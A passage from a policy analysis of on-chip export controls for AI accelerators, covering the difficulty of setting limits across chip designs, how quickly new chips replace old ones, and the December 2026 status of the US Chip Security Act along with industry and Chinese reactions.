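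Limits that make sense for one design can also be badly wrong for another. O'Gara and colleagues list the variety of chips and networks among the open problems. Suppose a rule allows an unlicensed user to connect up to 64 accelerators. That many Cerebras chips, each a whole wafer, would form a very powerful cluster, while 64 of Groq's first chips could not hold even a 70-billion-weight model, which needs more than 300. A limit on total operations would be fairer but would have no clear meaning for an optical chip that does part of its arithmetic in analogue form.

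A guarantee processor would probably also work better with chips that have a lot of their own memory, because they send less data to the outside. Each Groq chip holds little of a model and has to exchange data constantly with the others, so a processor that inspected all this traffic could slow the chips down a great deal.

A standard for messages would remain usable longer than a standard circuit. It could specify how a checker sends a random number, what a signed report contains and who holds the keys, while letting each designer decide how to produce the report. The guarantee-processor proposal recommends open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which several companies could share. If one of them went bankrupt, the others would still have engineers who understood the design. But a flaw in a shared design could affect chips from every vendor that uses it.

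CSET favours letting companies first try their own methods for location checks. The Commerce Department could later require the ones that worked best. This suits an industry with many designs, but more chips could ship without a good check in the meantime.

### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Ansari's timetable of five and a half to eight years for on-chip controls comes from a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues. If chip companies started in January 2027, the first chips with full controls would ship between mid-2028 and early 2031. Wide use would take four more years, until between mid-2032 and early 2035.

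The four years for wide use may be too pessimistic, because the world is adding chips so quickly. If total capacity grows by a factor of g each year and owners keep their old chips, the share of capacity that is less than t years old is:

**new share = 1 − 1/gᵗ**

Epoch AI has estimated that AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, chips added in the past year make up 70% of capacity, and chips added in the past two years make up 91%.

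| Yearly growth | New share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 80% |

Rapid growth in computing capacity is a strong argument that turnover helps chip controls. If capacity keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year, a control built into every new chip will cover most of the world's capacity within a year, and a flaw in one generation of chips will soon affect only a small share of the total. Bankruptcies also matter less, because if a vendor with 1% of capacity fails, its chips will account for less than 0.1% two years later.

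Slower growth weakens the argument, and growth may slow because factories are already full. Incomplete adoption weakens it more. If only a fraction c of new capacity carries the control, the controlled share is c × (1 − 1/gᵗ). If only Nvidia adopts the control (c = 0.65), the share is 59% after two years and never exceeds 65%.

Old chips also shrink only as a share of the total. Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Even if every chip sold since then had carried a control, those 20 million would still exist, apart from the ones that had broken or that owners had scrapped. One per cent of them is 200,000, as many as the bankrupt company sold in the example. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 200,000 of them would perform this many operations in 100 days:

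**200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 7 × 10²⁶**

That is more than the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4, the largest training run of 2025. It will be modest compared with the leading runs of 2030, but the resulting model could be as capable as Grok 4, or more capable with better methods.

Better methods can make a shrinking stock of old chips more useful. Suppose that each year owners scrap 20% of their old chips and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3. For that ability, the stock's effective compute then grows by a factor of 2.4 each year (0.8 × 3).

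Fast growth also adds uncontrolled capacity until the control is ready. At 3.3-fold a year, capacity grows sixfold in 18 months, and all of it is uncontrolled if the new chips lack the feature. An early, fairly simple control could therefore do more good than an excellent one that arrives three years later, at least if engineers can improve it in the next generation.

Old chips matter little to an export ban once they are a few per cent of the total, but a treaty would also have to cover them, by registering them, moving them into monitored data centres or buying them back.

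### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but Congress was close to passing it. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and its two companion bills to the annual defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, Faisal reports, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

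Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, has set out the deadlines in the text that a House committee approved in March. If the bill became law in December 2026 with that text, they would be:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Exported advanced chips must have some security mechanism | December 2027 |
| Exporters must report chips that they can't confirm are in an approved place | December 2027 |
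| The department finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| The department may require the stronger mechanisms | December 2030 |

The May 2025 version had allowed only 180 days for each of the first two steps and one year for the assessment. Rehman also objects that on-site audits, one of the methods the text accepts, need only be "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips first. The March text allows but does not require the department to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, although this record is the part of the bill that would help a future treaty most.

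The bill applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it would not cover the many accelerators in American data centres. It may also miss some unusual designs. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) required location checks for chips in particular export-control categories, including the one that uses the arithmetic formula. If the final law keeps that definition, a fast-memory chip that falls below the formula's limits would not need a location check.

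The Semiconductor Industry Association raised its doubts about tracking in March 2026, after its member Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia's representatives had a more positive answer for Congressman Bill Foster, which he recalled as "yeah, of course we can do this," but they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). CSET, whose assessment is between the two, thinks location checks are affordable and would give investigators useful leads, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

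Sellers abroad worry about delays. Richard Rudometkin, the head of sales at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules on remote access meant another layer of checks for honest customers and risked "vilifying an entire region". But he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval for GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that location checks would give governments less reason to restrict whole countries because of smuggling, since they could see where chips are.

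In July 2026 the Chinese government denounced all three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A year earlier its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors or "kill switches" and argued that they shouldn't have them. Other importing countries could have the same fear, especially about licences, because whoever controls the signing key could stop their data centres during a dispute. A location check is easier for them to accept because it can't turn anything off.

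On-site audits would be least affected if vendors failed or designs changed. An inspector can match serial numbers against a list whether the chip is a GPU or a wafer-scale processor, even if its maker no longer exists. But audits need staff and the host country's consent, and they become expensive as the number of chips grows. CSET therefore prefers automatic location checks for routine use, with inspectors investigating chips that don't respond as expected.
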